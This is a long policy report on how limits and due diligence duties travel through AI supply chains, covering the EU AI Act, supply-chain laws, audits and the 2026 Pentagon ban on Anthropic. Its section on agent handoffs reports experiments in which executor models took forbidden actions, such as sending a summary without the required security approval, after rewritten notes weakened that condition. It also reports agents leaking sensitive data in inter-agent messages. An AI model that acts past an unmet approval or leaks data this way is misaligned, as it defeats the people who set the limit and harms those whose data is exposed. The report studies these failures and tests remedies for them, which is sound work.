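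Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A free program that straightens scanned pages would therefore need no agreement, but an open-weight language model might. The European Commission's *Recital 89*, part of the act's preamble, encourages developers of exempt components to publish documentation anyway. The requirement for a written agreement seems hard to apply in the benefits example, where the model's maker does not know that the translation company exists. The licence and the published documentation might together count as a written agreement, but the article does not make this clear.

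Article 53(1)(b) applies to the makers of general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses the models in a high-risk system. Makers must write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own products, and keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the act. It must also include the model's acceptable use policies, which helps to pass the maker's limits on to the next company.

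Models under a free and open-source licence are also exempt from this duty if their parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. The licence has to let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, so a behavioural-use licence may not qualify. A maker who uses one could therefore still have to provide documentation to the model's users.

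### What happens to a limit when one agent briefs another

Even if every contract in the chain includes the agency's ban on recommendations, the models usually receive the ban only as a sentence in a prompt, which an agent may shorten or rephrase when it instructs the next agent.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what such rewriting does to a limit. Each of their invented office tasks included a condition that someone had to meet before a certain action. In one, a company wants to send out a summary about a vendor before a deadline but lacks the required security approval. One model reviews the full file and notices this. A handoff note is then generated for another model, the executor, which chooses an action without seeing the full file. In one example, the note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline.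 The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

The main experiment had 1,296 trials with six model configurations, including versions of Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. In every trial, the reviewer correctly spotted the missing condition. When the note repeated the condition directly, the executor never took the forbidden action. When the note left the unresolved approval for a later party to handle, it lost or weakened the condition in 76.7% of trials, and the executor took the forbidden action in 60.8%.

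A smaller comparison, with 48 trials for each kind of note, varied how heavily the notes compressed the information:

| Kind of note | Notes that lost or weakened the condition | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Condition repeated directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary, one handoff | 25% | 0% |
| Normal summary, two handoffs | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed, three handoffs | 100% | 83.3% |
| Heavily compressed, four handoffs | 100% | 79.2% |

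The table does not show how much damage each extra agent does, because the sequences differed in more than the number of handoffs. The researchers simulated the longer sequences, and the notes for three and four handoffs also stressed a shared wish to deliver.

The percentages also don't measure how often real systems lose limits, because Sun and colleagues designed most of the notes to put the condition under pressure. They also instructed the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop it. A more suspicious executor would have done better. Results also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action in the main experiment, while one configuration of DS-V4-Pro did so in 58.3% of its trials. The experiment does show that a limit can fail even when an earlier agent understood it correctly and the note still mentions its subject.

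*AppSci-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often information is ordinarily lost between agents, because nobody deliberately weakened the handoffs. It tests whether AI systems can build other AI tools. An orchestrating agent delegates coding to a sub-agent that receives only what the orchestrator writes to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a necessary detail but never passed it on. In one case, the detail was the name of the field that held a contract for review, so the finished tool never received the contract.

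Most of the losses occurred in compliance review tasks, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. Some of this gap may exist because harder tasks cause more losses and also lower scores. The missing information included technical details as well as rules, so 9.9% is only a rough guide to how often an agent would drop a ban on recommendations.

Agents can also pass on too much information. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks of sensitive data in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to others. Messages between agents leaked data at a rate of 68.8%, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. An auditor who read only the outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

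In the benefits example, the orchestrating agent might send the translation agent the man's whole file when only the four Vietnamese pages need translating. The summary that reaches the agency could still contain no unnecessary medical details. The agency would have to inspect the messages between the agents to discover the leak, and those messages are on the platform's servers.

### Binding, stated and enforced limits

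A limit can bind a company by contract, appear in an agent's instructions, or be enforced by software that prevents the forbidden action. Each of these can exist without the others. The consultancy may have agreed to the ban on recommendations without anyone putting it in a prompt. An engineer may also have written a limit into a prompt when no contract requires it, and may later delete it.

Anthropic notes that its automatic safeguards may block a request even when the user has not broken its usage policy. For example, they might block a summary of a doctor's letter because the letter describes an overdose.

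The agency's limits differ in which of these methods can work:

| Limit | In the agents' instructions | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Do not recommend an outcome | Useful, but an agent may lose or weaken it | A second program can look for recommendations, and will miss some |
| Use only the listed translation companies | Useful, but an agent may ignore it | The platform can block all other addresses |
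| Do not train on the appeals | Little use, since the agent does not control what its operator keeps | The platform can withhold text, but cannot control copies it has sent |
| An official must read the original appeal | A reminder can accompany the summary | The agency's system can hold the decision until the official opens the file, but cannot make anyone read it |

Contracts matter most for the ban on training, because it concerns what a company does on its own servers. A block in the platform's software would help the agency enforce the list of translation companies more than another promise would. A ban on recommendations is hard to enforce by contract or software, because whether a sentence is a recommendation depends on its meaning. For example, "The medical evidence strongly supports the claim" recommends an outcome without using the word "recommend".

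Sun and colleagues compared two remedies for weakened notes, using the same 64 notes for each test. Without any remedy, the executor took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When they told it to check for visible authorisation before acting, the figure fell to 1.6%. Stricter instructions, or a simulated result from a permissions database, reduced it to zero. But these were only words in a prompt, which the executor could have ignored. An enforced limit would be a sending tool that does not work until the approval exists. Access tokens, which are digital credentials that list what an agent may do, can enforce limits in the same way between companies.

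Checking at the end does not correct the misleading note. In the experiment, 95.3% of the notes still omitted or weakened the condition, although the executor now behaved well. An official who tested only the final action would find nothing wrong, but the danger would return if another agent used the same note without the check.

The other remedy was to put the missing information back into the note. When Sun and colleagues restored all of it, forbidden actions fell to zero and the executor recognised the condition in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. In a related test with newly written notes, a label with an instruction to stop was enough to prevent every forbidden action. Restoring only the description of the missing condition left the rate of forbidden actions at 73.4%.

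The platform could copy this method with little effort by attaching the agency's limits to every handoff as fixed text that no agent may rewrite. Its contract with the translation company would need to require that company's software to keep the text attached as well. A label alone would not be enough, because an agent that stops also needs information on what is missing and who can approve it. Otherwise the man's appeal could sit untouched while each company assumed that another was dealing with it.

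## Due diligence: a duty to look beyond the direct supplier

The agency's limits can accompany a handoff only if someone has written them down and every company in the chain has agreed to pass them on. Due diligence laws instead require a company to look for harm in its supply chain, prevent it where possible and help to put it right, even if the company has no contract with the firm that causes the harm. Under such a law, the consultancy in the benefits example would have to find out what happens to the appeals below the document platform in the chain, whatever its contract with the platform covers.

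A company that accepts a flow-down clause usually promises a result, such as no training on the appeals, while due diligence requires it to make an effort. If the consultancy investigates carefully and still misses that the translation company trains on the letters, it may have broken its promise to the agency but met its due diligence duty. Meeting that duty does little for the man whose letter ends up in a training set. But a duty to investigate can cover harm that nobody foresaw when drafting the contract, and companies may accept it for distant suppliers whose conduct they cannot guarantee.

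### Finding and ranking harm

The modern form of the idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They ask companies to assess how their business affects people's rights, act on what they find, track whether the action works and communicate what they have done. A company that caused or contributed to harm should also help remedy it.

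The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, sets out similar steps. A company writes the duty into its policies, identifies harm, stops or prevents it, tracks the results, reports on them and helps with remedies. The voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) applies these steps to AI. It covers suppliers of inputs such as cloud hosting, companies that develop or run AI systems, and businesses that use them. This includes every company in the benefits example, but not the agency. The guidance does not set a fixed list of risks, so that it won't go out of date. OECD Watch, in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, calls the failure to identify AI's human and environmental risks "a serious gap".

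Under the guidance, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most significant, judged by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. If summaries sometimes omit a date, a few people may go months without a payment, but the agency can decide their appeals again. If the translation company trains a model on the letters, most of the people affected may never notice, but the letters are very hard to remove from the model. The consultancy could reasonably begin with either problem, as long as it can explain its choice and keeps watching the other.

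A company's next step depends on its involvement in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop and remedy it, and one that contributes to harm should end its contribution and remedy its share. If a company is only linked to the harm through a business relationship, the guidance calls for it to use its leverage, meaning its influence over the other company.

If the translation company trains on the letters, it causes the harm. The platform may be contributing if it chose the company for its low price, knowing that the price depended on keeping the texts. The consultancy is probably only linked to the harm, so the guidance doesn't expect it to compensate the man. However, the OECD warns that a company that keeps buying and does nothing may become a contributor over time.

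### Four laws and their triggers

Some due diligence duties are law, and the main difference between them is what makes a company look past its direct supplier.

| Law | What makes the company look further | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | Its own survey of its business finds an area where severe harm is likely | Appropriate measures to find and address the harm |
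| German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act | "Substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation at an indirect supplier | An appropriate response to that violation |
| US conflict-minerals rule | Its products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold | An inquiry into origin, followed in some cases by due diligence and a fuller report |
| US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Its goods contain inputs from Xinjiang or from a listed company | Clear and convincing evidence that nobody used forced labour |

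Only the EU directive could easily cover what happens to the man's letter. According to KPMG Law's *Supply chain act reporting obligation no longer applies sanctions reduced*, the directive also requires companies to look for threats to privacy, whereas the German act mostly concerns labour conditions and some environmental damage. The two American laws apply to physical goods, but a government could use them as models for a rule on AI services.

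### The EU directive after the 2026 amendments

The EU adopted its directive in 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. The amending directive, (EU) 2026/470, entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The duty now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million in the 2024 version. It also applies to non-EU companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the directive into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, and companies must comply from July 2029.

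Under the final text from the Council of the EU, a company begins with a scoping exercise to identify the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, using information it can reasonably get without writing to its suppliers. It then assesses those areas in depth. A consultancy large enough to fall under the directive might pick out AI services that handle health records.

At this second stage, the consultancy may ask business partners only for information it needs. If a partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the consultancy must first check whether it can reasonably get the answer elsewhere. The translation company has fewer than 5,000, but nobody else knows what it does with old letters, so the consultancy could ask it. Where reasonable, the consultancy should put the question directly to the company where harm is most likely, rather than going through the platform. But if two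 areas look equally bad, it may start with the one that involves its direct partners, in this case the platform.

If the consultancy finds a problem, it can seek a contractual assurance from the translation company, although the two have no contract yet. As a last resort, it must suspend the relevant business relationship where the governing law allows this, unless suspension would do manifestly more harm than the problem itself. A company that took appropriate measures and still missed the harm faces no penalty. Otherwise, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover.

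The amendments also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so national law will determine whether the man can sue. But the directive requires companies to run a complaints procedure, which gives him a way to complain that flow-down clauses normally don't.

A large American cloud host could also fall under the directive, but it mostly requires companies to examine their suppliers. On the customer side, the directive covers only the distribution, transport and storage of products, so the host would not have to examine what consultancies or benefits agencies do with its AI services.

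### Waiting for "substantiated knowledge"

The German act, known as the LkSG, requires companies to analyze risks at their direct suppliers regularly. They have to examine an indirect supplier only once they have factual indications, such as a complaint or a press report, that a violation there is possible. This saves unnecessary work, since most distant suppliers of most companies are doing nothing wrong, but it also gives companies a reason not to find out about violations. The act partly makes up for this by requiring a complaints procedure that people can use to report problems at indirect suppliers.

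The trigger would work badly for AI services because their violations leave few signs. Injured workers can talk to a journalist, and neighbours can see polluted water. But if the translation company trains on the man's letter, he sees nothing he could report. Unless an employee speaks up, the consultancy may never gain the knowledge that would oblige it to look.

The German government has also been loosening the act. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) describes a bill that would end companies' duty to report and narrow the grounds for fines. In September 2025 the economy ministry told the regulator, BAFA, to pursue only "serious" violations. DIHK's *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act* points out that the bill would leave the basic due diligence duties in place. In July 2026, however, the governing coalition agreed that only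 a few large companies should still have to check on human rights in their supply chains. Van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026) puts the number at 150. In August ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that the ministry was systematically weakening BAFA's checks.

### Conflict minerals and the smelter

The American minerals rule has the longest record. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo profit from the mining of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Congress therefore told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to make companies report on their use of these metals. Companies have filed reports every year since 2014. They must first make a reasonable inquiry into where the metals came from. If the inquiry suggests the metals came from the Congo or a neighbouring country, they must investigate the source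 and chain of custody.

A phone maker may be many tiers away from the mine and have about 1,000 suppliers. Most companies therefore try to identify the smelter or refiner, which GAO calls a "choke point" because relatively few plants process the world's ore. The phone maker surveys its suppliers to learn which smelters they use, then compares the names with a list of smelters that have passed an independent audit. Upstream of the smelter, some schemes seal ore in tagged bags at the mine.

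GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. It estimated that 79% of companies used data from smelter audits, but that 62% of the companies that carried out due diligence could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. Earlier GAO reviews estimated the second figure at 67% for 2015 (GAO, 2016), 44% for 2020 and 53% for 2022. The margins of error are up to ten percentage points, but there is no sign of steady improvement.

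In 2023, 63% of companies reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from after their first inquiries, up from 49% in 2015. Among companies doing due diligence, the share able to say whether their minerals had financed armed groups also rose, from about 3% to 15%. These figures measure what companies report, though, and a company that admits it does not know may have looked harder than one that reports an answer.

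GAO found no evidence that the rule had achieved its main aim of reducing violence in the eastern Congo, and found that it was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged President Trump to consider ending the disclosure requirements, or at least to revise or waive them. Companies still had to file that month, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), although the SEC was not enforcing some of the due diligence provisions.

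The supplier surveys ran into problems that AI companies would probably have too. An estimated 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers listed the smelters behind all their products, even ones the customer had never bought. A document platform could send the consultancy a list of every service it uses for any customer, and the list would be accurate but would not show who handled the appeals. Some distributors refused to answer because they had not made the product, and a cloud host might refuse to answer questions about a model for the same reason.

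### Presuming the worst until someone proves otherwise

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, US law has presumed since 21 June 2022 that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on an official list, involve forced labour, as USTR's *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update* (2025) explains. The goods may not enter the United States unless the importer proves otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence", which Debevoise's *Trump Administration Issues 2025 UFLPA Strategy and Related Updates* (2025) describes as a heightened standard. The link to Xinjiang can be at any tier of the supply chain. For example, customs officers may detain a shirt sewn in a second country because of the Xinjiang cotton in it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Five More Priority Enforcement Sectors for Forced Labor Law* explains.

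Under a similar rule, the benefits agency might presume that an unapproved company had handled an appeal unless the consultancy produced a complete record of the appeal's route. If the record was missing or incomplete, the agency could refuse the summary without having to find the violation itself. The consultancy would therefore have a strong reason to buy only from platforms that keep records. The rule would be reasonable for establishing which companies received the letter, because a platform can log that, but unfair for establishing whether a company trained a model on it, because even an honest company could hardly prove that it had not.

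It is unclear how strictly American officials apply such a standard. Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* notes that customs releases a high share of detained shipments, and suggests that the agency lacks the staff to apply the standard consistently. Customs may also have released shipments because importers showed that their goods had no connection with Xinjiang, in which case the presumption never applied. The law also relies on a list of named companies, which the government extended again in October 2026 by adding three genetics-testing firms (Thompson Hine, 2026). Bans on named AI suppliers raise similar tracing problems.

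### Weak audits and pressure on small suppliers

All four designs depend on someone checking distant companies, and such checks can fail badly. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. The factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, an international labour standard, weeks earlier.

One likely reason for poor audits is that the audited company often chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned pollution auditors to industrial plants at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors passed far fewer plants that exceeded the pollution limit than auditors under the usual arrangement did, and the plants then cut their pollution. The method would work better for AI audits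 of things a second inspector can recheck, such as how long a server keeps files, than for audits of training.

Large buyers can also meet their duties by passing the work to small suppliers. EU lawmakers call this the "trickle-down effect", and in 2026 they limited requests for information to contain it. If forty customers each send the translation company a questionnaire that takes half a day to answer, answering them all takes one employee about a month. The company may start copying its answers from one form to the next, and then the customers learn very little.

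Some buyers may simply drop suppliers that are hard to check. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, published by an employer-funded German economic institute, reports that German goods imports from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, the first year of the German act. The comparison covers only one year, and lower prices for energy and raw materials may explain part of the fall. In the benefits example, the platform could avoid questions by replacing the small translation company with a large cloud host's translation service. That might improve security, but it would make the platform more dependent on the host.

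Model contract clauses from a working group of the American Bar Association, revised in 2021, divide the work more fairly. They replace the supplier's guarantee that no abuse will occur with a promise by both sides to carry out due diligence. The buyer also promises to buy responsibly, for example by paying enough and allowing enough time for the supplier to comply. If harm occurs, the parties try to repair it before the buyer cancels. Under such a contract, the platform might pay the translation company extra to delete each letter after translating it.

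Buyers have some reason to worry that sharing responsibility will weaken their claims, because a supplier that breaks a rule can blame the buyer's low price. But a guarantee the supplier cannot afford to keep does not protect the man's letter either. A greater difficulty is that the clauses are meant to make powerful buyers use their power with more restraint, so they offer little to a buyer that has no power over its supplier.

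### When the supplier is stronger than the buyer

Due diligence works best when the company with the duty can influence the companies below it. A clothing brand that buys half of a factory's output can demand new fire exits. The consultancy may account for a tiny fraction of the cloud host's sales, and the host or model developer would hardly notice if it left. The OECD guidance notes that developers of general-purpose AI are among the suppliers that may be "difficult or impossible to disengage from". It advises a company in that position to record the problem, keep monitoring the supplier and review its decision if circumstances change.

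The imbalance can change, however. Another OECD report finds that prices for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on, have fallen and that the technical lead has repeatedly passed from one developer to another. A platform that can switch between developers has some leverage over each. The same report still forecasts that the structural risks to competition will grow, because computing power, data and skills are concentrated in a few companies. Switching also doesn't help the platform get better terms on a point where all the developers offer much the same ones.

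In the benefits example, the platform has more bargaining power on one branch of the chain than on the other. The translation company is small and the platform may be one of its largest customers, so due diligence could work there much as it does for a clothing brand. On the other branch, the cloud host and the developer are far larger than the platform. The translation company buys nothing from the maker of the open-weight model, so it cannot put pressure on the maker, but it can replace the model whenever it likes.

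Buyers with little influence over a supplier can act together, and the OECD guidance encourages this within the limits of competition law. A government buying for many agencies has more influence than one consultancy, as GSA's negotiations showed. A regulator such as the Irish Data Protection Commission can influence a supplier without being its customer.

Because model makers can cut off access, they could also push their customers to be more careful. A developer might, for example, require every platform that works on benefits claims to show how people review the results. This could improve the consultancy's behaviour, but not the developer's. The developer also can't look closely at every customer. The guidance says that a maker of a general-purpose system may be linked to harm through thousands of business relationships, and advises such companies to focus on the areas of greatest risk.

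### Services that change quickly and text that shows no origin

An audit of a smelter usually remains informative for a while because the smelter stays in one place for decades, but an AI service can change within minutes. The amended EU directive requires companies to reassess their measures at least every five years, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. It also requires them to reassess without undue delay after a significant change. That requirement suits AI better but, like GSA's seven-day reporting duty, it depends on someone noticing the change.

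Assessing a fixed pool of companies is more practical than assessing each route. If the platform's agent can choose among three translation companies, and each of these can use either of two server companies and either of two open-weight models, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible routes but only 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 companies, which the consultancy could examine in advance. Like a whitelist, this works only if every agent keeps to the pool, and it cannot show which route a particular letter took.

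Text also carries no reliable sign of which model produced it. The OECD describes detecting the origin of digital content at internet scale as extremely difficult, because people can manipulate the attached data. Refined metal is similar in this respect, since nobody can tell by looking at a bar of tin which mine it came from. This is partly why audits concentrate on the smelter, the last place where ore from different mines is still separate.

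A bigger difference is that data can be copied. An auditor can compare the weight of the ore a smelter bought with the weight of the metal it sold, and a large gap suggests undeclared sources. If the translation company copies a letter, it still returns the complete translation, so the auditor would have to examine the company's storage and training systems to detect the copying.

### Could model makers and cloud hosts play the smelter's part?

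The OECD guidance suggests that a few large AI companies could serve as "control points". These are places in a supply chain with good visibility or leverage, usually because a small number of companies there deal with many others and already face regulation or audits. The guidance mentions chipmakers, foundation models and very large online platforms. Checking whether a control point does its own due diligence gives "some comfort", in the OECD's words, without the need to examine every company.

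If 2,000 customers want to know whether the same cloud host keeps their texts, one thorough audit could replace 2,000 questionnaires. The host would also find it easier to admit one auditor than 2,000, and small customers would get a better answer than they could get alone.

In the minerals trade, smelters are few and nearly all the ore passes through them. In the benefits example, no company matches this description:

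| Company | Do a few such companies serve most buyers? | What passes through it? | What an audit could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the commercial model | Yes | The English text at most | How the developer tests and changes the model, and what it trains on |
| Cloud host | Yes | The English text | How long the host keeps text, and who can read it |
| Document platform | Probably not | The whole appeal | Which services the agent called, and what it sent them |
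| Translation company | No | The Vietnamese pages | What the company keeps, and where its servers are |

Audits of model makers and cloud hosts would therefore miss the translation branch, where the original letter goes. Everything in a single appeal passes through the platform, which makes it the natural place to check, but there may be hundreds of such platforms. The large companies could sensibly undergo shared audits, while the consultancy checks the platform itself. The platform would then have to account for its smaller suppliers.

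An audit of the developer would be most like a smelter audit if it looked at how the developer obtained its training data. One of the OECD's examples involves workers who label disturbing medical images for a data supplier without psychological support. The harm is upstream of the developer, just as the mine is upstream of the smelter, and thousands of customers are linked to it in the same way. In the man's case, the concern is mostly about information that flows from the agency to the developer, so an auditor would have to examine what the developer does with that information.

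Participation in smelter audits is partly voluntary, and some smelters have left, arguing that many of their direct customers aren't subject to the SEC rule. Large model makers could do the same unless a regulator or a major buyer insists on audits. Smelters also treat the origin of their ore as a trade secret, so some audit schemes only tell customers whether a source is high-risk or low-risk. Model makers would probably want to keep details of their data and security private too. A short public verdict might be enough for the consultancy if it trusts the auditor, which is another reason to pay auditors from a common fund, as Gujarat did.

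Auditors would need to test systems as well as review documents. They could send the host invented letters that contain unusual phrases, and later check whether a new model reproduces the phrases. A match would be strong evidence of training on customers' texts, but the absence of a match would prove little, because models learn from far more text than they can repeat.

Strict audits at the large companies could also push work elsewhere. GAO suggests that violence spread around the Congo's gold mines partly because armed groups increasingly fought over gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals. Open-weight models may play a similar role in AI, because a platform that wants to avoid an audited host can download one and run it on rented servers, which the control-point audits would not cover.

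## Bans on named AI suppliers as a test of tracing

A ban on a named AI supplier covers every use, whereas a due diligence law lets a company address the worst risks first and leave others for later. If the benefits agency forbids anyone working on its appeals to use models from one developer, a single use at any tier breaks the ban, so the consultancy can promise to comply only if it knows every company and model in the chain. A ban on training is easier to follow because the translation company only has to control what happens to the letters it receives. To follow a ban on a developer, it also has to know who made every tool it bought from someone else.

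### The earlier ban on Huawei and ZTE

Congress imposed a ban of this kind in section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The section names Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese makers of telecommunications and surveillance equipment. Since 2019, it has barred US agencies from buying systems in which these companies' products are a substantial or essential component. Since 2020, it has also barred agencies from contracting with a firm that uses such systems itself, even for work unrelated to the government.

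Section 889 requires a much less thorough search than the ban suggests. Before declaring that it doesn't use the banned equipment, a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", which the purchasing rules define as a check of information it already has, without requiring an audit. The ban on a firm's own use also applied only to the prime contractor, which did not have to pass it on to subcontractors. A contractor could therefore comply without learning what equipment its suppliers used.

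This was a sensible compromise for hardware, since a router usually carries its maker's name and stays in place. Even so, other companies sold some of the banned cameras under their own brands. A model has no label, and a software company can replace the one it uses overnight without the company's customers noticing.

### Two laws and a post on X

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 was the first large test of such a ban on an AI supplier. The Pentagon wanted contract terms allowing it to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced on X that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

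The formal letters, which Anthropic received on 4 March, relied on two laws that differ in scope. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces. Its implementing rules cover technology bought for inclusion in such a system, but not equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers information technology much more broadly, including products in which the technology is only embedded or incidental.

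FASCSA normally applies to contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which they must pass on to all their subcontractors. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a contractor must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If an order could affect its supply chain, the contractor must make a reasonable inquiry, which again does not require an audit. It has three business days to report any banned product it finds and ten to report its response. Under the interim rule in the Federal Register (2023), officials must also add the clause when they extend an existing contract.

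Lawyers disagreed about whether the Anthropic designation had triggered these duties. FASCSA provides for broad exclusion and removal orders and, separately, for narrower actions on particular purchases under section 4713, which the Pentagon cited. In April the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) noted that the government had issued no exclusion order. Mayer Brown nevertheless advised contractors to make the inquiry and report what they found, and A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* gave similar advice. A cautious subcontractor might therefore have searched its systems while a competitor subject to the same law did not.

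Contractors also had to work out whether the ban covered their work for other customers. Anthropic argued that a designation under section 3252 could apply only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). In court, the government's lawyers largely agreed, accepting that contractors could use Claude for other work. They also accepted that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system without breaching the designation.

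FASCSA might forbid the same programming work. Its clause bans the use of a product "as part of the performance" of a contract, whether or not the government ever receives the product. The rules therefore differ on what a contractor has to look for:

| Rule | Inside what the government receives | As a tool for the government's work | For other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Banned | Banned | Banned for the prime contractor |
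| Section 3252 | Banned in national security systems | Allowed under a general licence, according to the government | Allowed |
| FASCSA clause | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Hegseth's post | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The FASCSA test helps with tracing because it applies to use in performing the contract. It therefore does not matter whether an agent's call to an outside service counts as subcontracting, which can be hard to settle. If the document platform calls a banned model to summarise an appeal, it has used the model, whatever its contract with the model's supplier.

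### Finding Claude below the first supplier

In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to confirm in writing by the same deadline that they had fully complied. The memo ruled out the usual waivers and allowed only temporary exemptions in rare cases. This was far stricter than requiring a reasonable inquiry, because a firm can search its own records and still not know whether Claude is absent.

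The Pentagon reissued the memo on 2 April, moving the deadline from 2 to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory carried out the memo by telling contractors on 9 July to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it through an online form by 1 August, and remove it by 1 September.

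The laboratory's contractors had 23 days to answer, unless they had received an earlier notice. In a chain like the benefits example, that may be too short even if everyone cooperates. If the platform and the translation company each take a week to pass the question down and a week to pass the answer back, the consultancy waits 28 days, even if the translation company's supplier replies at once. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often build on each other's services, so users may not realise that an application relies on Anthropic.

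Technology trade associations described the search in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic. Their members had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Some members were using Claude to write code, and others to test products for security flaws. The brief states that a contractor often cannot readily tell whether Claude helped write a particular line of code. A security test is even harder to find afterwards because it may leave no trace in the product.

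The associations' point about code is convincing, even though they had an interest in making compliance look difficult. Code that a programmer accepted from Claude and then edited looks like any other code, and the programmer may not remember which parts Claude wrote. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Pentagon staff had widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If code written with Claude counted as a banned product, the department would have to search its own software too.

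*Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation*, from the law firm McCarter & English, advised contractors to map every dependency before removing anything, and to assume there were more than they expected. It also told them to write to the companies that manage their computers and security, because many contractors reach Claude through platforms shared with other customers.

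McCarter & English reports that AI tools had made it affordable for some small subcontractors to produce the paperwork for the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification. If a firm drafted its security plan with Claude two years ago, it is unclear whether that counts as using Claude to perform a current contract. The contract depends on that plan, which is still in force, but the firm doesn't have to run Claude again. A reasonable official would probably accept the plan, but a firm that has to confirm full compliance in writing can't be sure of that.

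Anthropic may be able to give only a partial account of where its models are used. It has records of its direct customers, but a customer may sell a product built on Claude to hundreds of other companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model and could not see the department's prompts. The companies that sell products built on Claude would often have the best records, because they know both that they use Claude and which customers they serve.

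A contractor that cannot separate its defence work from the rest may decide to stop using the supplier. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider this after the September court ruling described below, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The alternative is to keep two versions of the same system, one with Claude and one without. GSA had restored access to Anthropic's models for civilian agencies in April, so a consultancy with civilian and military clients could use Claude only for the civilian ones. It would have to ensure that no employee or agent sent a military file to the version that uses Claude. Dropping Claude is simpler, but it gives the ban a wider effect than the government's lawyers claimed.

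### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the California court ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The court also rejected Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. Section 3252 does not authorise the secretary to bar every defence contractor from working with a company regardless of whether the contractor's work involves national security systems.

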